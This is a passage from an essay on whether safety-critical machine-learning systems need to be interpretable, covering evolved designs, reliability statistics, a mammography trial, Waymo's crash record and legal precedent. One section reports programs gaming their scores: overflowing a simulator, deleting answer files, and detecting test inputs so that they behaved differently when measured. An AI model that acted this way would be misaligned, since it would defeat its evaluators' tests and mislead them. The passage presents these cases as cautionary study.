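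Inspection can sometimes prevent 30 misses with a single change, because a faulty rule affects every case it applies to. In the tree whose temperature limit of 0.7 is too high for the bearing grease, suppose that 40 of the misses are steady pumps between 0.65 and 0.7. An engineer who notices that the limit is too high can lower it to 0.65, which reduces the misses to 90 but also shuts down more sound pumps. As with the asthma rule, reading the model helps most with faults that nobody would have thought to test for.

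Designers can't assume that inspectors will find enough of these. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its errors. Inspectors may also cause new misses by changing a correct rule, so engineers should test the corrected monitor on fresh events before comparing it with the network.

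## Evolutionary methods and the difference between search and result

An evolutionary search varies its candidates at random, so nobody can predict exactly what it will find. But whether people can understand the result depends mostly on its form. A decision tree found by evolution, or one that copies a neural network's decisions, is as easy to read as a tree of the same size that an engineer wrote by hand. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, however, grouped evolved algorithms with complicated neural networks as hard to understand.

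### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The best-known evolutionary method is the genetic algorithm. Suppose one has to set the two limits in the pump's decision tree. The monitor stops a pump if its temperature t is above a limit T or its vibration v is above a limit V. The plant has records of eight pumps that ran without a monitor.

| Pump | t | v | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Sound |
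| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Sound |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.30 | Sound |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.85 | Sound |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.10 | Failed |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Failed |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.95 | Failed |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.92 | Failed |

Each candidate is a pair of limits, and the algorithm begins with four random pairs. It scores them on the records, giving each candidate 3 penalty points for every failing pump it leaves running and 1 for every sound pump it stops.

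| Candidate | T | V | Failures missed | False alarms | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Selection keeps A and B as parents and discards the others. Crossover combines the parents. One child gets its temperature limit (0.65) from B and its vibration limit (0.90) from A. The other child gets the remaining temperature limit (0.80) and vibration limit (0.50). Mutation makes a small random change to each child, say from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first and from 0.80 to 0.77 in the second. The first child now has no penalty, and the second has a penalty of 5 points. The two parents and two children form the next generation, and the algorithm scores, selects and varies again.

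Another run would probably end with different limits. Any temperature limit from 0.62 to just below 0.68 gives a perfect score on these records if the vibration limit is between 0.85 and 0.95, so a second search might stop at 0.67 and 0.93. But once a search has stopped, its result is two numbers that engineers can freeze, read, test and prove things about, as they could if a colleague had chosen them.

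### What the search can produce

The same procedure works on anything that a computer can copy, vary and score.

| What evolves | Example | What a person can learn by reading the result |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of numbers | The pump's two limits | What each number does, if the inputs have a clear meaning |
| The weights of a neural network | A player of a video game | Very little if the network is large |
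| The connections of a circuit | A detector that tells two tones apart | The wiring, but perhaps not how it works |
| A formula | An estimate of a bearing's remaining life | The whole calculation, if the formula is short |
| Program code | A sorting program | The whole calculation, if someone has time to review the code |

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example of the second row, a player for the Atari game Q\*bert that a team at the University of Freiburg trained with an evolutionary method. Networks for such games take in the pixels on the screen and often have millions of weights. An inspector would find an evolved network about as hard to read as one with the same layout trained by the usual method of small corrections, because the opacity comes from the network.

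### Thompson's circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the classic example of an evolved design that people struggled to understand. Thompson evolved the circuit on a chip whose connections software can rearrange. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of 100 cells in one corner of the chip. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, and 0 volts for the other. This was difficult because the chip had no clock and each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, while the waves the circuit had to time were roughly 100,000 times as long.

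Thompson kept a population of 50. The best candidate passed unchanged into each new generation, and the other 49 places went to children of randomly selected parents, with higher scorers more likely to be selected. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per child. Each candidate ran on the real chip for five seconds while instruments measured how far its output differed between the tones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit switched cleanly between 5 and 0 volts.

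Thompson had the complete wiring diagram but could not explain the circuit from it. Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding cells at constant values and checking whether the output got worse. Only 32 cells were needed, and some of these had no connected path to the output. They may have acted through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. Researchers who later probed the circuit ruled out most explanations but still could not explain how it measured the length of a pulse. Even a partial analysis can answer a question that matters for safety, however. This one showed that every pulse returned the circuit to the same stable state, which makes a sudden change in behaviour after months of use unlikely.

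The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the chip had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, although 100 more generations of evolution there restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed scoring future candidates on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could not succeed by relying on one chip's peculiarities.

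Much of this opacity resulted from Thompson's choices. Engineers normally divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise nobody could work out what it will do. Thompson left out these restrictions to see what the search would do with the chip's full physical behaviour. Someone who needed a circuit for a safety function could have kept them, though this would have meant a larger circuit or perhaps a failed search. But restrictions may not always be enough. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell with evolved oscillators, in which even the designs that followed the rules were often impossible to understand when analysed later.

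### Candidates that exploit a flawed score

An evolutionary search favours whatever scores well, and a candidate may score well without doing what the designer intended. In one safety-critical case collected by Lehman and colleagues, Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. A simulator scored the candidates, partly by how little stress they put on the aircraft and its pilot.

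Almost immediately, the search produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The winning programs applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no force and no stress. On a real ship, a force that large could wreck the aircraft.

Tests written by people can have similar gaps. GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolution, scores a candidate by how many tests it passes. When researchers gave it a sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave full marks to it and every other candidate.

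A candidate can also behave differently in a test than in use. While studying small self-copying programs, Ofria wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment with fixed inputs. After a while, speeds in the main environment rose anyway. The surviving programs stopped copying themselves whenever they received the test inputs, so the test did not measure their true speed. Making the test inputs match those in the main environment helped but did not solve the problem. Ofria finally had to compare each program's speed with its ancestors' in the main environment.

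We can't estimate from these stories how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose 32 of them. The stories do show that exploiting a score is a different problem from opacity. Anyone who reads a sorting program that always returns an empty list can see what is wrong with it. The Q\*bert player exploited a previously unknown bug that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, but people could see this only by watching the game, not by inspecting the player's weights.

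Any training method can exploit a flawed score, but evolutionary search has more opportunities to do so. The usual way to train a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. An evolutionary search needs only the score, so engineers can run it on a real chip, an old simulator or a folder of test files, any of which may contain faults that the search can exploit.

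### The ST5 antenna

An evolved design can also be useful when nobody would have thought of its shape. NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission needed an antenna for three satellites about half a metre across. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved it as a list of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how strongly each candidate would transmit in different directions and how well it matched the radio at the mission's two frequencies. The program multiplied the penalties for these properties to score each candidate.

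The first evolved antenna had four identical arms. While it was in flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the antenna also had to work straight overhead. A design with four symmetrical arms cannot transmit in that direction, so the team switched to a single bent wire and changed how it scored designs. They had a new prototype in less than a month. It met the requirements in a test chamber that absorbs stray radio waves, and the satellites carried it into space on 22 March 2006. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, it was the first computer-evolved hardware to fly in space.

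A contractor had already designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. On a model of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93%, and one of each achieved 80%. The evolved antenna also took one person about three months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's. These results cover only one contractor's design, so they don't show that evolution is generally better than conventional antenna design.

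The team could rely on tests because a bent wire has no memory and makes no decisions, and engineers can measure its signal in every relevant direction at both frequencies. They didn't need to know why each bend was where it was. Thompson's circuit depended on temperature and on the particular piece of silicon, which a test at room temperature on one chip would not have revealed. The ST5 search also ended before launch, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, treats the use of AI only during design as a separate case. But NASA would have lost data and perhaps a satellite if the antenna had failed, whereas a failed pump monitor might injure someone, so the antenna's success is weak evidence of how much testing a safety function needs.

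### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, usually with an evolutionary algorithm. Suppose engineers want to predict how many weeks a bearing will last. Two candidates might be 40 − 30·t and 50 − 20·t·v. Crossover can replace the t in the first formula with the t·v from the second, giving 40 − 30·t·v. Mutation might then change 30 to 32, or turn a multiplication into an addition.

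If the search ended with 40 − 32·t·v, an engineer could spot a problem in a few seconds. When vibration (v) is zero, the formula predicts 40 weeks at any temperature (t), so a hot pump that runs smoothly would appear to be in perfect condition. An ordinary accuracy test might miss this error if the records contained few such pumps.

Formulas of this kind can be quite accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, 137 for regression and 79 for binary classification. Symbolic regression was tested only on the regression datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) had the best average rank, with symbolic regression in the group just behind it, but the difference between the two methods' accuracy scores was not statistically significant.

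They also tested each method on a kind of distribution shift by removing a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and testing on that quarter. For the bearings, this could mean training on those that lasted more than ten weeks and testing on those that failed sooner. Symbolic regression remained among the best methods. It also performed well with many inputs and with few records. With more records it fell behind, apparently because the search favored short formulas so strongly that it missed finer patterns. Running it for longer did not help.

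That preference for short formulas helps address Mitchell's 1998 warning that evolved programs tend to be long and full of irrelevant pieces. A search that penalizes every extra term tends to drop the useless ones. But it may also drop a term that matters, so the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* did not test any opaque models, so it does not show how much accuracy a designer would give up by using a formula. TabArena provides an indirect clue, since the EBM ranks far below the best neural networks there, but those results come from different datasets. The findings of *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also apply more directly to estimating a bearing's remaining life than to deciding whether to stop a pump, which is a yes-or-no task.

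### Evolved program code

Since 2025, evolutionary methods have increasingly produced ordinary program code. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a large language model performs the mutation. It receives some of the better programs found so far, along with advice from the user, and writes new versions of them (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The system then compiles and scores the new programs and keeps only correct ones with high scores (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025) work in a similar way.

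Older evolutionary methods changed programs by swapping or altering pieces at random, which is one reason their results could be hard to follow. A language model makes changes that fit the structure of the code, so the result looks more like something a programmer would write. But a well-written program can still be too long to check. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve can change code spread over many files. A reviewer may struggle to check all of that code, as an assessor would with a decision tree that has a million leaves.

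The best evidence on what these searches do comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 rounds, and they kept every program so they could return to any point in a run and try something different.

The search was hard to repeat. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score in their run, the researchers gave a language model the same instructions ten more times. The model nearly always wrote a working program, but almost never the same one. The new versions typically reached about 76% of the original's score. A pump maker who repeated such a search each year would get a different monitor each time, and an assessor would have to start the review again. The maker can avoid this by keeping the program that has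 already passed review.

The results were easier to examine than the search. Pelleriti and colleagues could change the numbers in a program, remove parts of it and see what happened. In 13 of 15 cases, adjusting the numbers in a program from the middle of a run matched or beat all the remaining rounds of evolution. The chain of changes from the starting program to the final one was also short, with a median of six steps for the mathematical tasks and four for the programming contests. A reviewer who already trusts the starting program might be able to check these changes one by one, although some rewrite large parts of the code.

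High scores were sometimes misleading here too. The programming contests had a public score, which guided the search, and separate hidden tests. Two of the four systems did worse on the hidden tests for at least 30% of their problems, even as their public scores rose. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. The researchers could inspect the code in both cases, but they saw the drop only when they ran the hidden tests.

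### When evolved models belong with neural networks

Grouping evolved algorithms with neural networks as opaque is reasonable when the search produces a large set of weights, a circuit whose parts can interact freely, or a long program that nobody has tried to shorten. Many people who called evolved designs opaque in the 1990s were probably thinking of the last two. The grouping no longer holds as a general rule about evolution, and it never held for short lists of numbers. A designer can require before the search begins that the result be a tree with at most ten comparisons or a formula with at most five terms. Randomness in the search will then not make the result harder to read, though the limit may make it less accurate.

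This reasoning assumes that the search stops before anyone depends on the result. Some robots continue searching while they work. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues built in 2015 to cope with broken legs. An evolutionary search in a simulator first produced a large collection of ways to walk. When the real robot is damaged, it tries some of them and takes less than two minutes to settle on one that works.

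Engineers can examine the collection in advance, but they can't tell which gait the robot will choose. The collection may also contain gaits they didn't expect. Cully's team had searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and assumed that walking without using any feet was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. If people worked near such a robot, its designers would need limits on speed and force that held for every gait in the collection.

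## Whether tested reliability can replace understanding

NASA relied on tests of the ST5 antenna without knowing why each bend in the wire was where it was. Similarly, doctors often prescribe drugs that have worked in trials without knowing how they work. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the example of drugs to argue that medicine should not reject an accurate model just because it is opaque. If his argument also holds for machinery, a pump maker could use a network it can't interpret, as long as it tested the network for long enough.

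### London's argument from medicine

London starts with why people expect experts to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can say what load a bridge will bear and why, because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter and can calculate their effects. A good explanation is therefore a sign that the bridge is safe, and it lets other people check the engineer's decision.

Doctors rarely have knowledge of that kind. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and when London wrote, researchers were still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both drugs, because patients got better. They also draw on associations that nobody can inspect when they judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment. So an opaque model would not bring a new kind of decision into medicine.

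London also argues that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and retinol had higher rates of cancer and death than the control group. About half of the drugs that reach the last phase of testing fail there, although researchers had some reason to expect each to work.

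A less accurate model misses more disease, and London concludes that medical models should not have to be interpretable where doctors know little about the underlying causes. London argues that regulators should instead restrict each model to the particular task that developers have shown it can do. Developers usually test accuracy only on records held back from training, but London wants them to test each model on several datasets, compare it with normal care in a trial that measures patient outcomes, and keep auditing it in use.

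London's argument that tested reliability can replace explanation assumes that we don't know the underlying causes. That assumption is weak for a pump monitor, because engineers know why bearings overheat. The monitor is closer to a bridge, whose behavior engineers can explain, than to lithium, which doctors prescribe without fully knowing how it works, so London's own reasoning supports asking for an explanation. The argument fits a camera system that detects hands inside a press much better, since nobody has a theory of which patterns of pixels make up a hand.

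### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

London responds to the apparent counterexample of the asthma rule by arguing that the model correctly predicted deaths under normal care, but that nobody had tested it for setting priorities. The remedy is to test the model for the decision people will use it to make. London adds that a readable model can encourage the mistake, because readers see a link between asthma and survival and take it for cause and effect.

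Relying on tested reliability requires someone to notice that the tested job and the real job differ, and in the pneumonia project people noticed by reading the rule. A trial that used the model to prioritize patients might also have exposed the fault, but patients with asthma would have received too little care until the results came in. A trial can also miss a fault that affects few people. If the bad rule had concerned a condition that 1 patient in 10,000 has, a trial of 5,000 patients would more likely than not have included nobody with it.

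Aspirin is also the same molecule in every hospital, whereas an image model's input depends on the scanner, its settings and the patients. A hospital that buys a new scanner may in effect be using an untested model. London foresees this and asks developers to look for the conditions in which the model becomes inaccurate, but developers of an opaque model largely have to guess which conditions to try. An engineer who can see that a pump monitor relies on vibration at one frequency knows to test it again when the plant changes the motor.

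Whether a person checks the output also matters, and a pump monitor acts without that check. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Safety functions differ from drugs most in how rarely they are allowed to fail. A trial of a few thousand people can show whether a drug works because recoveries and relapses are common. A safety function may have to run for thousands of years between dangerous failures, which is longer than any trial can last.

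### What a clean test record proves

If a monitor has dangerous failures at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without one is e^(−λn). When λ is 3/n, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%, and any higher rate makes it smaller. After n hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. The table gives the failure-free test time needed to support this claim for three target rates.

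| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One device | 100 devices | 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years | 34 years |

The top row is the limit for SIL 1 in continuous use. The bottom row is the usual target for a key aircraft component. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if the component meets this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure of it, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

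The hours in the table assume that the monitor never fails during the test. If it fails once and engineers leave it unchanged, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 54 years of running instead of 34.

Littlewood and Strigini also estimate that a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours, if nothing else is known about it. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. A short test can justify more confidence than this only if the engineer had strong grounds for it beforehand. For example, to believe after a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours, an engineer must have more or less believed it before the test.

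The developer's record is one possible ground for confidence, but even if eight out of eight earlier products met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the ninth only a 90% chance of doing so, and it assumes that all nine are alike.

Functions that act on demand are much easier to test, because engineers can create the demand. After 300 successful shutdowns in a row, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 demands, and after 30,000 it is 1 in 10,000. If a test rig can overheat a pump and reset it in ten minutes, the first series takes about two days and the second about seven months. But the tests have to be as varied as real emergencies. Engineers would learn almost nothing about a cracked bearing from repeating the same overheating test 30,000 times.

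### Copies, simulators and voting

Running many copies of a system at once is the most obvious way to shorten a test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and that 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. Makers of pumps and cars can test more copies, since they may have thousands of their products in use.

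Test hours from many copies of a system can be added together only if the copies meet different situations. A thousand monitors replaying the same recording provide no more evidence than one. Adding copies also can't replace testing over a longer period. A hundred pumps that run from November to March collect more than 300,000 hours, but no pump runs in a heatwave or with a bearing that has been in service for five years.

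Simulation is a quicker way to collect test hours. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulated plant at 100 times real speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. The result would be only as good as the simulator, as Feldt found with the software for stopping aircraft. Someone also has to decide whether each output was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program.

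Engineers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by having three separately written versions of a program vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. This result would require only a modest amount of testing, but it depends on the versions failing independently. If they don't, Butler and Finelli calculate that the rate could be as high as 1 in 100 per hour.

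Evidence suggests that different versions of a program don't fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini think one reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Three neural networks trained on the same maintenance records would probably also fail on many of the same inputs. Engineers could test for joint failures directly, but ruling them out takes as many hours as testing the whole system, which redundancy was meant to avoid.

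### Updates and new conditions

A record of failure-free operation applies only to the version of the software that produced it. An update that fixes one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the new version for a long time. Retraining a network can change every weight in it, so an engineer can't argue that most of the program is unchanged since testing. If a maker with 10,000 monitors in use retrained them every month, no version would run for more than about 7.3 million hours in total, and the upper bound on the failure rate could never fall below 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

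Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

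Distribution shift can weaken a record without any change to the software. Suppose the pump monitors have run for 300,000 hours without a failure, but only 3,000 of those hours were with thin oil. The bound for pumps as a whole is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, but a plant that uses only thin oil can rely on just the 3,000 hours, which give a bound of 10⁻³, a hundred times weaker. The calculation is simple if someone suspected that the type of oil mattered and recorded it.

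### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden is close to what London asked for. In breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI system scored each scan for risk, used the score to send it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the AI, then counted interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan.

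| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the AI was not much worse than normal screening. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the normal rate, with a 95% range from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly passed. The 12% reduction in later diagnoses that ecancer reported is the best single estimate, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

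The evidence for the gain in sensitivity is stronger, since a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the AI had no effect. Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because some of them might never have caused illness. But the gain came in invasive cancers rather than the earliest kind, which has not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and this counts in the AI's favour.

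The trial gives good evidence that Swedish screening can use this AI to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, and nobody had to understand the AI's calculations to establish this. It does not show how the AI would perform alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan. It also did not include a readable model for comparison or measure deaths, and it could easily have missed a rare fault. If the AI made some dangerous error in 1 woman in 100,000, there was about a 59% chance that the error would never occur among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group.

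Another limit is that trials take years, and the software may change in the meantime. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the result appeared in January 2026. A hospital that buys a newer version of the software relies partly on the assumption that the developer has not made it worse.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most outcome evidence for a learned system that controls a physical hazard. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of human drivers' crashes in the same areas.

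| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, but the human figures are harder to estimate. Nobody randomly assigned journeys to Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo weights the human figures towards the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the human rate of serious crashes for underreporting, so that comparison may understate its advantage.

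An independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal reports on automated vehicles with state records of human crashes. According to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, the study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. Benzinga (2026) reports that the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% lower. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and years, but the gap suggests that the result depends heavily on which crashes researchers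 count and which human drivers they choose for comparison.

Crash reports help explain the rates. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo was at fault, it had usually been too cautious. One Waymo that was not approved for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a traffic lane. Two other vehicles collided while passing it, and a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

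#### Deaths and very rare failures

Even this record is too short to establish much about the death rate. If Waymo's cars had caused no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the death rate on American roads as a whole. Engineers sometimes set a target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per driving hour for road vehicles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 13.6 million hours, so a record with no dangerous failures would show only that the rate is below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that the cars meet the target would take about 6 billion miles without such a failure, all with the same software.

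The conditions also keep changing. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it was preparing driverless service in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa and testing its system in a new type of car. Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways. The company paused its freeway service in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix.

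#### School buses

Crash rates can also fail to reveal dangerous behavior. US investigators documented Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that no collisions were reported. The incidents therefore added nothing to the crash rate, although a child could have been crossing. Waymo said it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November 2025. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after 17 November 2025.

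People found this fault by watching the cars, without inspecting the model's weights. Outcome evidence can therefore catch such problems if it includes broken rules and near misses as well as crashes. But someone has to decide which outcomes to count, much as a verification engineer has to decide which properties to prove.

### When test results are enough

Test results can replace understanding when the acceptable failure rate is not very low, the test conditions match those of use, and the software stays unchanged for long enough. For a pump monitor that acts on demand, engineers could show in days that it fails less than once in 100 demands, and in about three weeks that it fails less than once in 1,000. Testing may be easier still when the alternative is a person who makes frequent mistakes. Waymo showed that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and this took far fewer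 miles than it would take to show that they meet an aircraft-style target.

A dangerous machine has no operating record before its first use, so reliability in service can't justify that use. Waymo had to decide whether its cars were safe enough before it had any driverless miles. It says it assesses readiness by separate methods and uses crash data afterwards to check the result. Operators of a plant that handles explosive gas can't rely on its first few failures to learn whether it is safe. In such cases, and whenever the target failure rate is far lower than a test could demonstrate, engineers have to examine the design.

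Littlewood and Strigini did not think that proofs or good working methods could establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ either. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are improbable enough often turn out to be wrong. Reading a model or proving something about it can help remove particular faults, but it doesn't yield a failure rate.

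A designer can sometimes avoid needing such a low failure rate from the opaque part by adding a simple backup. Suppose a network lets a pump overheat once in 100,000 hours, and a thermal switch then fails to cut the power 1 time in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the pump burns out at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testing them separately takes 300,000 hours of pump time and 3,000 trials of the switch, whereas testing them together would take 300 million hours. But separate tests can't show that the failures are independent. An engineer can check the wiring diagram for a shared cause of failure, such as both parts using the same thermometer.

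## Legal principles cited as precedents

Engineers who check a wiring diagram for a shared cause of failure want transparency because it helps them find faults. Lawyers want it because people can object to decisions when officials have to give reasons, and they want predictability because people can plan when courts follow their earlier decisions. These principles are often cited in support of readable models, but they may require something else, and they developed from decisions about people rather than machines.

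### Stare decisis and planning

Bostrom and Yudkowsky base their argument for predictability on stare decisis. They admit that the principle may baffle an engineer, since it binds future decisions to past ones while technology keeps improving. They answer that a legal system has to give people a stable background against which they can improve their own lives, but does not have to find the best outcome for society. Two companies can sign a contract because they know how a court will enforce it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want borrowers to be able to plan around a lending algorithm in the same way.

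Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court defended precedent in similar terms in 1932, writing that it usually matters more to have a settled rule than to have the right one, provided a legislature can correct the mistake. Where correction was practically impossible, as with the Constitution, he thought the court should be more willing to overrule itself. By that reasoning, a lender should keep its model unchanged only if someone has the power to change a bad rule.

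In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the same court said that precedent carries the most weight in cases about property and contracts, where people have relied on the existing rule, and less in cases about procedure and evidence. Contracts are therefore the most favourable example Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have chosen. The comparison suits mortgages fairly well, since a family may save for years towards a deposit it expects to be enough, but it suits a spam filter much less well, because hardly anyone makes plans that depend on how the filter works.

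### How courts depart from precedent

Courts can distinguish an earlier case, and so decline to follow it, by pointing to a relevant difference. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a husband's promise to pay his wife £30 a month, because couples living together on good terms don't normally intend such promises to be legally binding. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), the same court enforced a husband's written promise to transfer a house to his wife, because that couple had separated before he made it.

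Courts can also overrule their own earlier decisions. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated its decisions as binding on itself until 1966, when it announced that it would depart from them where this seemed right. In 1954 the US Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional, rejecting for schools the "separate but equal" doctrine it had accepted in 1896. Few people would now prefer that the court had followed the 1896 decision to keep the law predictable.

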